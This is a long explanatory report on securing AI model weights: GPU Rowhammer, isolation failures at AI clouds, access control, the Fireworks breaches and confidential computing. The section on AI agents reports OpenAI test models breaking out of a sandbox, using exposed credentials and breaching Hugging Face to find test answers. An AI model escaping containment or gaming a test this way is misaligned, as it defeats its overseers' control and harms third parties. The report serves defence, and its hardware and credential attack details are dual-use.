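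None of these attacks has worked on the accelerators that frontier developers mainly use. Those have high-bandwidth memory, and GPUHammer found no bit flips on one such chip, the A100. GPUThor's patterns also failed on the A30, which has the same type of memory, and on several other cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. These chips may still be vulnerable. The researchers suspect that some need more sophisticated patterns, and according to GPUBreach, Nvidia's own notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. For now, Rowhammer is a strong reason not to share workstation cards but only a modest concern for a large training cluster.

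Dividing hardware so that tenants never share a memory bank removes much of the danger between them, because the original attack required a shared bank. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature does this by splitting a GPU's memory by channel. Giving each tenant a whole GPU has the same effect.

For operators who have to keep the affected cards, Nvidia recommends error correction, an active IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and limits on untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. The monitoring is imperfect because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its members that GPUThor also has no number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. A scanner that only looks up catalog numbers will therefore miss it.

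### What SemiAnalysis could reach as a customer

The Toronto experiments took expertise and patience. Much simpler methods worked in commercial clouds when SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI cloud providers, tried them between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports extensive tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers and lighter checks of many more. "Neoclouds" are specialist AI clouds, but the tests also included large general clouds such as Microsoft's Azure.

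The testers worked from the position of an ordinary customer. They compared the installed software with published security bulletins, looked for configuration mistakes and interviewed providers and their customers. They used only publicly known vulnerabilities, some more than three years old. They wrote most of the code for demonstrating attacks by hand or with open-weight models, because the leading closed models refused to help. They attacked another tenant's programs only where they controlled both accounts.

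Several of the problems were in InfiniBand networks, which separate tenants with partition keys that determine which machines are visible to one another. One provider had created a new partition for its customer but left the default one active. With a standard diagnostic package, the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. On another cluster, they could see 80 machines but could not get their own four to communicate. That provider said it had rushed the cluster out before finishing setup.

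A leaked list of names is less serious than a stolen model, but an attacker can use it to identify other customers and decide where to look next. A monitoring dashboard at one provider exposed more. The testers' access token worked for every tenant's logs and measurements, and the dashboard separated customers only in what it displayed. The testers could see how busy other customers' GPUs were and read their project names. Those customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

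The most serious case combined several ordinary mistakes. A provider had put different tenants on the same nodes of a cluster run with Kubernetes (software that manages containers), against the published advice for the product it used. The software was at least two years out of date, network rules did not block traffic between tenants by default, and the agent that controls each machine was reachable from the internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to run code as another tenant and built one in an afternoon.

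Another tenant on that cluster sold access to open models. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and possibly changed the answers. Changed answers are particularly dangerous when an AI agent receives them and executes whatever commands they contain, because a failure of isolation in the cloud can then lead to an attack on a developer's laptop.

NVIDIAScape also still worked at several providers long after Nvidia had released a fix. The test program escaped from its container and gained root access to the surrounding VM, and the testers stopped there. In those cases, the VM served as the extra barrier that Wiz had recommended.

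Repair times ranged from less than a week, for an exposure that affected the intelligence agency, to a few months, for the shared Kubernetes cluster, whose provider needed repeated reminders. Every provider met SemiAnalysis's 90-day limit, and SemiAnalysis either verified each repair or received written confirmation of it. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis informed their customers and investors. A customer without that influence might wait longer for a repair.

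These results prove that basic failures of isolation exist at commercial providers with sensitive customers, but they don't show how common the failures are. The 25 providers were not a random sample, since they had given SemiAnalysis a cluster for its ratings. SemiAnalysis does not name most of the providers that failed, and it attributes many problems to "one provider" or "multiple providers" without giving a count for each type.

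The direction of the bias is also unclear. A provider that wants a good rating has reason to prepare its test cluster carefully, which would make the industry look better than it is, but the unfinished cluster shows that a loaned machine can also be worse than the normal product. Even a provider's average would not tell a buyer much, since Azure passed all the version checks in one comparison but ran an outdated Nvidia driver in another environment. A buyer should therefore test the environment it will use.

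Attackers are interested in this part of the industry. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, a model-serving company, where the damage reached customers including Cursor, Notion and Uber. These breaches do not show that isolation between tenants failed, since a breach can have many causes.

### What the previous tenant can leave behind

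Tenants who never use a server at the same time can still attack one another, because some parts of the machine keep their contents when the customer changes. The BMC is the most powerful of these. It should be reachable only from the provider's management network, but SemiAnalysis found BMC networks open to tenants. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which BMCs leaked passwords, allowed full remote control through insecure interfaces and gave attackers a route into the host.

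A bare-metal tenant may also be able to change the firmware that starts the server, which is just as hard to clean. Malicious code there can survive a factory reset and even a new hard drive.

Many AI servers contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, which providers may forget to clean. Providers use Nvidia's BlueField DPUs to enforce the separation between tenants' networks. However, BlueField's default mode treats the server's administrator as trusted. On a rented bare-metal server, that administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrict.

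SemiAnalysis checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server where the tenant had a path to the DPU. A tenant could use such a path to interfere with the rules that keep customers apart, or to install software on the DPU that remains after the provider reinstalls the server. Nvidia offers a zero-trust mode that closes the path. SemiAnalysis did not report a tenant who had used it, and neither SemiAnalysis nor Guo and Tomlinson describe a confirmed case of one cloud tenant infecting another through firmware. Such an attack would be hard to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring.

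Accelerator memory can also hold data from the previous customer. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the provider does not clear this memory properly, the next customer may be able to read fragments of sensitive data. They give no measurements, but the GPUThor team cites earlier experiments that recovered images and AI model outputs from leftover GPU memory. The same memory holds a model's weights during serving, so fragments of the model could leak in the same way.

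### Handing a server to the next tenant

SemiAnalysis criticizes providers that pass machines from one tenant to the next without setting them up from scratch. The order of the work matters, because a compromised lower layer can undo repairs to the layers above it. A provider could proceed as follows:

1. Disconnect the server from all tenant networks and storage, and cancel the old tenant's accounts and keys. Save the memory-error records, which may contain signs of a Rowhammer attack.
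2. Reinstall the BMC's firmware, change its passwords and confirm that only the management network can reach it.
3. Reinstall the startup firmware and the firmware of the GPUs, network cards and storage controllers. Reinstall the DPU's operating system as well, and put the card in zero-trust mode.
4. Compare all firmware with known good versions, using a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs.
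5. Erase the local drives and clear both the server's memory and the accelerators' memory.
6. Install a new operating system with current versions of the GPU driver, the container toolkit and runc. Switch on error correction and the IOMMU.
7. Add the server to the new tenant's network partition, remove it from the default partition and grant access only to the new tenant's storage.
8. Log in with the new tenant's rights and try to reach the BMC, the DPU and other customers' machines, files and dashboards. Hand over the server only if every attempt fails.

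The BMC comes before the startup firmware because it can modify that firmware. The fourth step is needed because a compromised component might falsely report a successful update. The last step probably gives the most benefit for the effort, since it needs only ordinary tools and would have caught both the visible InfiniBand machines and the dashboard token with full privileges. Providers should repeat it during the rental because a later network change can undo the separation.

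Even a perfect handover can't undo hardware tampering that happened before delivery. The handover also keeps an expensive server out of use, and a busy provider may skip steps, so a buyer should ask for a record of the steps completed.

### When to insist on single-tenant hardware

For a small model that anyone can download, a VM with its own GPU is usually enough, because the weights have little value to a thief and the VM protects the customer's data from the known container escapes. Time-slicing one GPU between programs saves more money, but only programs from the same customer should share a GPU this way.

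A customer should insist on whole servers when the weights are secret and worth stealing, or when it needs root access, because giving one tenant root on a shared host removes most of the separation between tenants. According to SemiAnalysis, frontier developers already rent bare-metal clusters and generally allow the provider only read-only access to their systems. Protecting the weights from the provider itself takes further measures, such as encrypted processing.

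A customer with a model that a state might want to steal should have its own high-speed network and storage as well as its own servers, because a single wrong partition key can make dedicated servers visible to every other tenant. This is expensive for a small job, but much less so for a developer that fills a cluster anyway, because it would leave little capacity idle.

"Single-tenant" can mean different things in a contract. A provider may reserve servers for one customer but still run them from a management plane that controls every customer's machines. The buyer should therefore ask separately who else uses the servers, the high-speed network, the storage, the monitoring system and the management plane.

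## Controlling which people, accounts and AI agents can reach the weights

Separate servers and networks do little to stop an attacker who logs in as someone with permission to read the weights. The attacker doesn't need to escape from a container or tamper with firmware, and their traffic can look like ordinary work. Operators therefore have to assume that someone will eventually steal an account, and limit what any one account can do.

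### Finding every reader

The first step is to list every person, program and key that can read the weights. People are usually the easiest to list. Training jobs save and reload checkpoints, serving clusters load the weights at start-up, and backup software copies whatever is in storage. Each runs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and some use keys that an engineer created long ago and forgot.

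The list should also include the accounts of people who cannot read the weights today but could give themselves access. These people include administrators of the account system, anyone who can reset the password of an account that can read the weights, and anyone who can change the code of a program that reads them. In a rented cluster, some of these people work for the provider. An operator that counts only the names on the storage permissions will probably greatly undercount who can reach the weights.

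### Replacing standing access with single requests

The second step is to remove standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not its holder is using it. Instead, a researcher who needs a checkpoint requests access to that checkpoint for a stated purpose, and the permission ends after a few hours. An attacker who steals the researcher's account probably won't be able to open the weights without making a new request, which leaves a record.

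The third step concerns credentials, such as the passwords, keys and tokens that account holders use to prove their identity. An operator can issue credentials that expire quickly, perhaps after an hour. It can also tie a credential to one device by keeping part of the proof in a security chip that never releases it, so a copy won't work on the attacker's own computer. Tying a credential to a device fails if the attacker controls the researcher's laptop, which is a good reason to give people who can read the weights a separate machine for this work. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues extend the idea to accelerators. Each chip would have to prove its identity with a key rooted in its hardware before exchanging data with another chip.

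Vendors sell many such products under the name "zero trust". The term is easiest to understand as a rule for individual requests. The system judges each request by who is making it, from which device and for what, and does not trust it more because it comes from inside the company's network. For example, an evaluation program might request access to one checkpoint. The system checks the program's identity, its machine and the approval for the evaluation, then allows it to read that checkpoint for two hours. If the program requests a different checkpoint a minute later, the system refuses because the approval does not cover it. Under an older design, the program might have logged in once and then read everything in the same storage.

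The term "zero trust" is an overstatement, because the operator still has to trust the system that evaluates requests and the people who write its rules. A request with valid credentials from the right device will also normally succeed.

### Two people, signed code and a way to cut access

The fourth step is to require two people for any export or decryption of the weights. The SL5 draft allows the operator to enforce this with software that holds the request until both people agree, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can decrypt anything alone. The split key seems safer for finished weights, because an administrator who can rewrite the approval rules still cannot produce the missing part of the key. At least one of the two people must be a custodian, the draft's most heavily vetted type of employee.

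NIST's general guidance, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. It also warns about emergencies in which waiting for a second person would be dangerous. One sensible arrangement requires two people to grant access but only one to cut it off. Approval requests should also be rare, since someone who receives forty a day will soon stop reading them.

Two-person approval achieves little if a single researcher can run any program on systems that handle the weights directly, because the program could leak them. The fifth step therefore allows only reviewed code with a valid cryptographic signature. The SL5 draft places these systems in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that blocks all other code. It also bans interactive coding there, the usual way of working, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once.

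Thiergart and colleagues warn that even with signatures, an attacker who controls the host computer could combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Firmware could check the whole sequence, or developers could merge small operations into larger units and verify those. The draft leaves open whether these methods are feasible for ordinary work such as training and fine-tuning.

The last step is to log every read of the weights and to practice revoking access. The logs belong where account holders can't alter them and the people who look for intruders can use them. Revocation needs practice because open sessions and copied keys may keep working after an account is disabled. A useful measure is the time from the decision to revoke someone's access until their last session or key stops working. If every credential expires after an hour and the system refuses to renew that person's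 credentials, that time can't be much longer than an hour.

### What the procedure costs researchers

Published measurements of these costs are scarce. The table gives rough assumptions for a well-run system, and an operator should replace them with its own figures.

| Step | What the researcher has to do | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| List all readers | Explain which jobs and keys are still in use | 2 hours, once |
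| Remove standing access | Request each checkpoint | 5 minutes per request, or half a day if a manager must decide |
| Short-lived credentials | Log in again | 2 minutes a day |
| Two-person approval | Wait for the second person | 30 minutes in office hours, or until morning |
| Reviewed, signed code | Wait for tests and review | 1 working day per change |
| Log and revoke | Nothing, unless the system cuts off the wrong person | 1 hour per mistake |

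Code review is by far the slowest step. A researcher who changes a program ten times while looking for a bug would wait two working weeks. The SL5 draft shortens the wait by letting people run unreviewed code in confined environments outside the enclaves, so a researcher can find most bugs with a small substitute model and submit the program for review once. This works less well for interpretability researchers, who study the inside of a model and may need the real weights to see the effect they are looking for. Their complaints deserve attention, because a researcher who can't get work done may look for a way around the rules.

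### A worked example

Suppose that 500 accounts can read the weights of a company's best model, and three administrators cannot read them but can change the access rules. A thief needs only one of these 503 accounts. The company cuts the readers to 20, of which 14 are people and six are programs. It then requires approval from two of the 14 people before any person can export or decrypt the weights. The six programs need no approval, because a serving cluster may have to restart at 3 a.m., when the approvers are likely to be asleep.

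The last column of the table assumes that each account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* accounts is stolen in a year is then 1 − 0.995^*n*.

| Stage | Readers | Single stolen accounts that suffice | Chance of at least one such theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 503 | 92% |
| Fewer readers | 20 | 23 | 11% |
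| Two approvals for people | 20 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Two approvals for rule changes | 20 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Programs' credentials tied to their machines | 20 | 0 | – |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from letting fewer people and programs read the weights. Once two approvals are required, a thief who goes through the staff must compromise two of the 14 staff accounts, and the chance of at least two being compromised in the same year is only about 0.2%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the programs and administrators, so requiring a third staff approval would add very little protection.

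The 0.2% is too low because account thefts are not independent. An attacker who has tricked one researcher will try the same trick on the rest of the team, and a single flaw in the company's laptop management could expose all 14 accounts. The zero in the last row covers only stolen accounts, and an attacker who takes over a serving machine can still read the weights in its memory.

### The Fireworks breaches

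Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, show how much an intruder can do with valid credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the public statements of the companies involved. On October 6, Fireworks discovered someone using its internal credentials. According to its first bulletin, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored secrets in those settings, including keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It has not explained how the intruder got the first credentials.

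The second breach came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. According to the company's November 9 bulletin, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the provider had a security incident on October 23. A day later, the intruder used it to reach the development machines and run an "unauthorized workload" that affected more customer data. A person familiar with the matter spoke of tens of thousands of files, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

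The November bulletin also revised the account of the first breach. Investigators had found that it affected account and billing information and, for a small group of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The public record of weight theft is therefore no longer completely empty, although nothing suggests that these weights belonged to a frontier developer. Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models. The group may have had little interest in the weights.

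Uber, the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. On October 7, an attacker used valid supplier credentials to read driver's license data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier, without setting off Uber's alerts. Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun to contain it a day earlier. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks started notifying customers on October 7. Uber did not hear until October 9, and then cut the connection.

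Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records still contained working credentials, which led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's extension marketplace served the tampered extension for about 11 hours on October 29, more than three weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach. An attacker could thus use a supplier's key to reach software being distributed to developers.

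Notion lost chat transcripts from less than 1% of its customers' workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that an intruder had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be affected too. Notion was right to disconnect before it had a complete account of the intrusion, but deleting the data could not recover copies that an intruder had already taken.

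### Stored secrets and suppliers

A permanent key lets a breach spread from one company to the next. If Cursor's key had expired after each job, or had worked only from a few known machines, the attacker would probably have found it much harder to use. David recommends restricting every supplier's key by purpose and network, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practicing how to cut a supplier off. A developer should include its suppliers' accounts in its list of readers. It should also search stored transcripts and logs for credentials, since people paste passwords into chats. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted.

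Storing less data also helps, but a buyer has to check which services a provider's promise covers. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks' ordinary service for running models doesn't store prompts or answers by default, and that Fireworks found no sign that any had leaked from it. Notion's lost transcripts were in a dataset it used for a separate classification feature, so a promise about the ordinary service would not have covered them.

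The outside cloud provider is the harder problem, because Fireworks' customers may not have known about it. The SL5 draft would require companies to pass security requirements down through their suppliers' contracts and to examine fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. A small customer has little power to insist on that, but it can ask where the supplier keeps its development machines and whether those machines can reach customer data.

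Fireworks' repairs resembled the access procedure, but they came late. It replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges, and restricted network routes. It also suspended some services, including self-service uploads and downloads of datasets, and moved some training jobs into an isolated environment. Anyone weighing the delays that stricter access causes researchers should also count these interruptions.

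### Vetting the people who remain

An employee who abuses legitimate access has valid credentials and the right device. Two-person approval helps, and the SL5 draft adds five "sensitivity levels" for staff, from SenL-1 for basic company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. A company would assign a level to every position and review that level each year.

| Level | Screening | Obligations added |
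|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Detailed disclosure form, with new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus verified interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
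| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also becomes stricter at each level. It starts with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, and for custodians it includes close observation of how they use the protected systems. Only custodians may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

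The disclosure form imitates the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private parties may lawfully use, so a spy with a well-prepared false history might pass. Most people who guard commercial weights cannot get a government clearance because, as RAND explains, it requires a federal agency as sponsor and an official need for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues suggest addressing this through new legislation, information sharing with the government or contracts that involve classified work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo names personnel security as one of the main needs of a proposed national program to reach SL5. Until some such measure is in place, a company should treat vetting as a way to catch careless or visibly compromised people and rely on technical limits against a trained spy.

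Employees have good reasons to object to all this. The form asks for a lot of private information, which then becomes a target for thieves, and the monitoring continues throughout their employment. NIST's guidance says personnel records can reveal early signs of an insider threat, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, but warns that using them raises serious privacy concerns. State law may also prevent some of the monitoring. The SL5 draft leaves open whether such monitoring is feasible in California, which regulates background investigations and personal data, and in Illinois, which regulates biometric data such as fingerprints.

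The fairness objection is at least as serious, since rules on foreign contacts burden immigrants and people with family abroad most. The draft has no settled method for screening non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, directs federal vetting staff to treat people with "fairness, dignity, and respect" and forbids unlawful discrimination. A private employer could adopt the same principle, give reasons for a refusal and let the employee appeal to someone outside the security team.

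Both objections are stronger when a company vets everyone intensively. Limiting how many people can read the weights therefore protects employees as well as the weights. A company with 20 such people can confine the most intrusive checks to a few people who chose the role, but one with 500 has to investigate much of its research staff or accept weaker vetting.

### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent reads files and runs programs with the permissions of some account. Each agent should have its own account, with a named person responsible for it and permissions that expire when the task ends. Using the account of the person who started the agent is convenient, but it gives the agent all of that person's access, and reviewers cannot tell from the logs which of them did what.

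The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows why these controls matter. It began at OpenAI, which was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), the escaped models moved through OpenAI's research systems before they reached Hugging Face, where they were looking for the answers to the test.

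On the way, the models used a customer's testing environment at the cloud platform Modal. Modal's chief technology officer explained in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the customer had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code there. Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI also found a few cases in which the models had used account credentials that their owners had left publicly exposed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

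This does not show how often an ordinary agent with its safeguards on would behave this way. The models also found previously unknown flaws that better account management would not have removed. But frontier developers regularly have to test their models with weakened safeguards, and the research systems around such a test may have access to weights. The models were pursuing an ordinary goal, a high score, so an operator can't rely on an agent having no reason to cross a boundary.

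An agent's machine should hold only the credentials needed for the current task, and these should not work anywhere else, so that the agent has nothing useful to steal. The machine should have no outside network connection by default. If a task needs one, the operator can allow named destinations and have a separate team try to get past the restrictions before the agent starts. Every internal service it can contact is also part of the boundary that contains the agent. A developer that rents a testing environment elsewhere has to check that strangers cannot log in to it.

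AI agents also act faster than human account holders. The July attack ran over one weekend, and investigators later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs. A manager who reviews unusual access on Monday morning would have been too late. The operator needs an automatic cut-off for agent accounts, even if it sometimes stops legitimate work.

An agent's approval should never count as one of the two approvals needed to export or decrypt weights. Two agents that run the same model may share the same flaw, and a person who reads only an agent's summary of a request adds little independent checking. The SL5 draft lets models write and run their own experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, but code for the enclaves must still be tested and signed. As agents write more code, human review will become a bottleneck, and companies will want AI models to do it instead.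 Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to deceive AI reviewers. An AI reviewer can reasonably reject bad code before a person reads it, but a person should still decide what gets signed.

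## Protecting weights from the operator of the machine

Even strict rules about which accounts can read the weights do not restrict whoever runs the machine that holds them. A developer that rents computing can encrypt its checkpoints in storage and every file it sends over the network, but accelerators cannot do arithmetic on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the serving software has to decrypt the weights in memory before using them. The hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant with enough privileges, or someone with physical access to the server could read them there, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

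Encrypted storage protects against someone who steals a drive or copies a backup. It does little against the provider's administrators, because the decryption key has to be on the provider's machine. Confidential computing tries to protect against administrators by keeping the key and the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and releasing the key only after checking what is running there.

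### How the key reaches the weights

On current servers, the TEE has two parts. The processor protects a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The developer uploads only encrypted weights, and the process then runs as follows:

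1. The processor starts the confidential VM and computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, which changes if anyone alters that software. The GPU starts in confidential mode and records its firmware in a similar way.
2. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of what is running, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer.
3. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of acceptable versions.
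4. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential VM.
5. Software in the VM decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the trip over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. The GPU decrypts them on arrival.
6. Users' prompts arrive encrypted, and the software in the VM decrypts them. It encrypts each answer before sending it back.

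| Step | Whom the developer has to trust | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fingerprint | The chip manufacturers and their firmware | A false fingerprint hides altered software |
| 2. Signed reports | The manufacturers, and anyone who has had the chance to extract a chip's keys | A fake machine passes as a real one |
| 3. Check | Whoever runs the verifier and writes the list | A version with known flaws passes |
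| 4. Key release | The key server's administrators | The key goes to an unchecked machine |
| 5. Use of the weights | The authors of all the software in the VM | The software leaks the weights from inside |
| 6. Answers | The same authors | The software keeps copies of prompts or answers |

The table omits the cloud provider because the design is meant to remove the need to trust it. But the developer can easily end up trusting the provider again by letting it run both the verifier and the key server. The developer should therefore run them itself or choose someone independent of the provider to do so. The provider can still switch the machine off, since a TEE does not guarantee service.

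*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of Nvidia's design, points out that the confidential VM has full privileges to configure the GPU. An intruder who exploits a bug in the serving software is already inside the protected area. Attestation will still correctly report that the approved software is running, because the approved software contains the bug.

Sources also disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights there as encrypted, but they did not audit the system's security. Yin and Wang (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026) and Jain, Go and Mahajan (*CloakLM*, 2026) write that the hardware blocks unauthorized access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Jain and colleagues explain that encryption would slow the GPU too much. Their account seems right, since Yin and Wang found that calculations inside the GPU ran at 99.8% of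 normal speed. Someone who could physically read the memory chips would therefore find unencrypted weights.

### What a tenant with several GPUs cannot check

A large model needs several GPUs, and on Nvidia's bigger servers these exchange data through NVSwitch chips. Yin and Wang tested this arrangement on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the provider can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two confidential tenants ran at the same time, and each could see only its own two GPUs.

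Those tenants could verify the processor's evidence, the GPUs' reports and the apparent health of the connections, but not the provider's Fabric Manager (the program that sets up the groups) or the routing tables that determine where GPUs can send data to each other. A tenant with a single GPU does not depend on either. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs should limit what a wrong route reveals, but the tenant must still trust the provider for part of the system that attestation was supposed to cover. Yin and Wang suggest moving the Fabric Manager into a VM that tenants can check and signing its routing settings.

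### What protection costs in speed

In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia claims 98% of normal performance with confidential computing switched on. Independent measurements support this for some workloads but not others. The table combines results from Asad and Grunseid (B200) and from Yin and Wang (B300), all with Intel TDX. Overhead is the loss in tokens per second for serving and the extra time per step for training.

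| Workload | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), tuned software, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200 | About 3% |
| The same | 4 B200 | 1.5% |
| The same, with 256-token answers | 8 B200 | 14% |
| Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 1 B300 | 21% |
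| The same, with one setting changed | 1 B300 | 9% |
| Training a dense model of 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 8 B200 | 13% |
| The same, 8-bit | 8 B200 | 24% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 | 11% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.)

Confidential mode slows communication with the GPU but hardly slows the arithmetic. In one of Asad and Grunseid's experiments, each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it crossed an encrypted channel. A popular serving program issued about 185 commands per step, which should have added about 2.2 milliseconds. With eight requests running together, the measured step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, rising from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. When a test program sent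 a whole step as one bundle, the slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Training involves a lot of this traffic because the GPUs combine their results at every step. The 8-bit training result may be worse than a well-tuned system would get, since 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit on this setup even without encryption.

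Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, and would benefit from low numbers, but they also published plenty of unfavorable ones. Asad and Grunseid changed only the confidential mode between paired runs on the same machine, so their comparisons are fairly convincing. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

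The slowdown from confidential mode can be larger on faster chips. Yin and Wang found that the same serving workload lost about 10% of its performance on a workstation-class RTX Pro 6000 but about 26% on a B300, because the faster GPU shortened everything except the encrypted transfers. Loading time also matters for a service that starts new machines whenever demand rises. A model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds to load with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode.

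Developers train frontier models across many servers, but no one seems to have published measurements of confidential training in that setup. Confidential mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually do. Data must instead go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to that processor's GPU, through encrypted links that run at about 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid describe this problem but do not measure it. Jain and colleagues note that Nvidia's protection does not extend to the InfiniBand and Ethernet networks between racks, so the developer would have to encrypt that traffic separately.

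A 13% increase would add about 12 days to a 90-day training run, and the increase could be much higher for a large cluster. Engineers would also lose detailed GPU profiling and precise timers, which confidential mode disables because they could leak data. For now, confidential serving is practical with the right software, but confidential training at frontier scale is unproven.

### Physical and software attacks

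In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. An attack published in 2026 needed no device.

| Attack | Equipment and access | Systems affected | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer that only listens; physical access | Intel SGX | A dictionary for decoding some encrypted values |
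| Battering RAM (2025) | Module costing under €50; physical access | Servers with DDR4 memory that use Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Power to read and change SGX-protected memory, and to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Device costing under $1,000; physical access | Servers with newer DDR5 memory that use Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Cryptographic keys, including some attestation keys |
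| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan processors | The root seed of the attestation key |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects parts of a program instead of a whole VM. Intel (2025) summarizes what WireTap and Battering RAM achieved against it. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, gives the price of the interposer it uses. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the startup checks. According to The Hacker News (2025), its owner can later flip a switch to redirect protected memory addresses.

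These attacks exploit a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The encrypted value depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address twice sends the same encrypted value to the memory chip. An attacker who watches long enough can learn which encrypted values correspond to which data without finding the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that processor makers would have to change the encryption hardware to fix this. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption also varied with every write.

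TEE.fail is the most worrying of the physical attacks for AI. According to its website, as quoted by The Hacker News, the attack in some cases extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines "in trusted status". The researchers used the keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, so that an attacker could run AI workloads without TEE protection. This required no flaw in Nvidia's GPUs, because their protection builds on the processor's.

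An attacker may not need to touch the developer's server. They could buy a server with the same processor, extract its attestation key at leisure and use it to make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE. A key server that accepts any valid attestation report might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Developers can make this harder by accepting reports only from chips whose identities they recorded at delivery.

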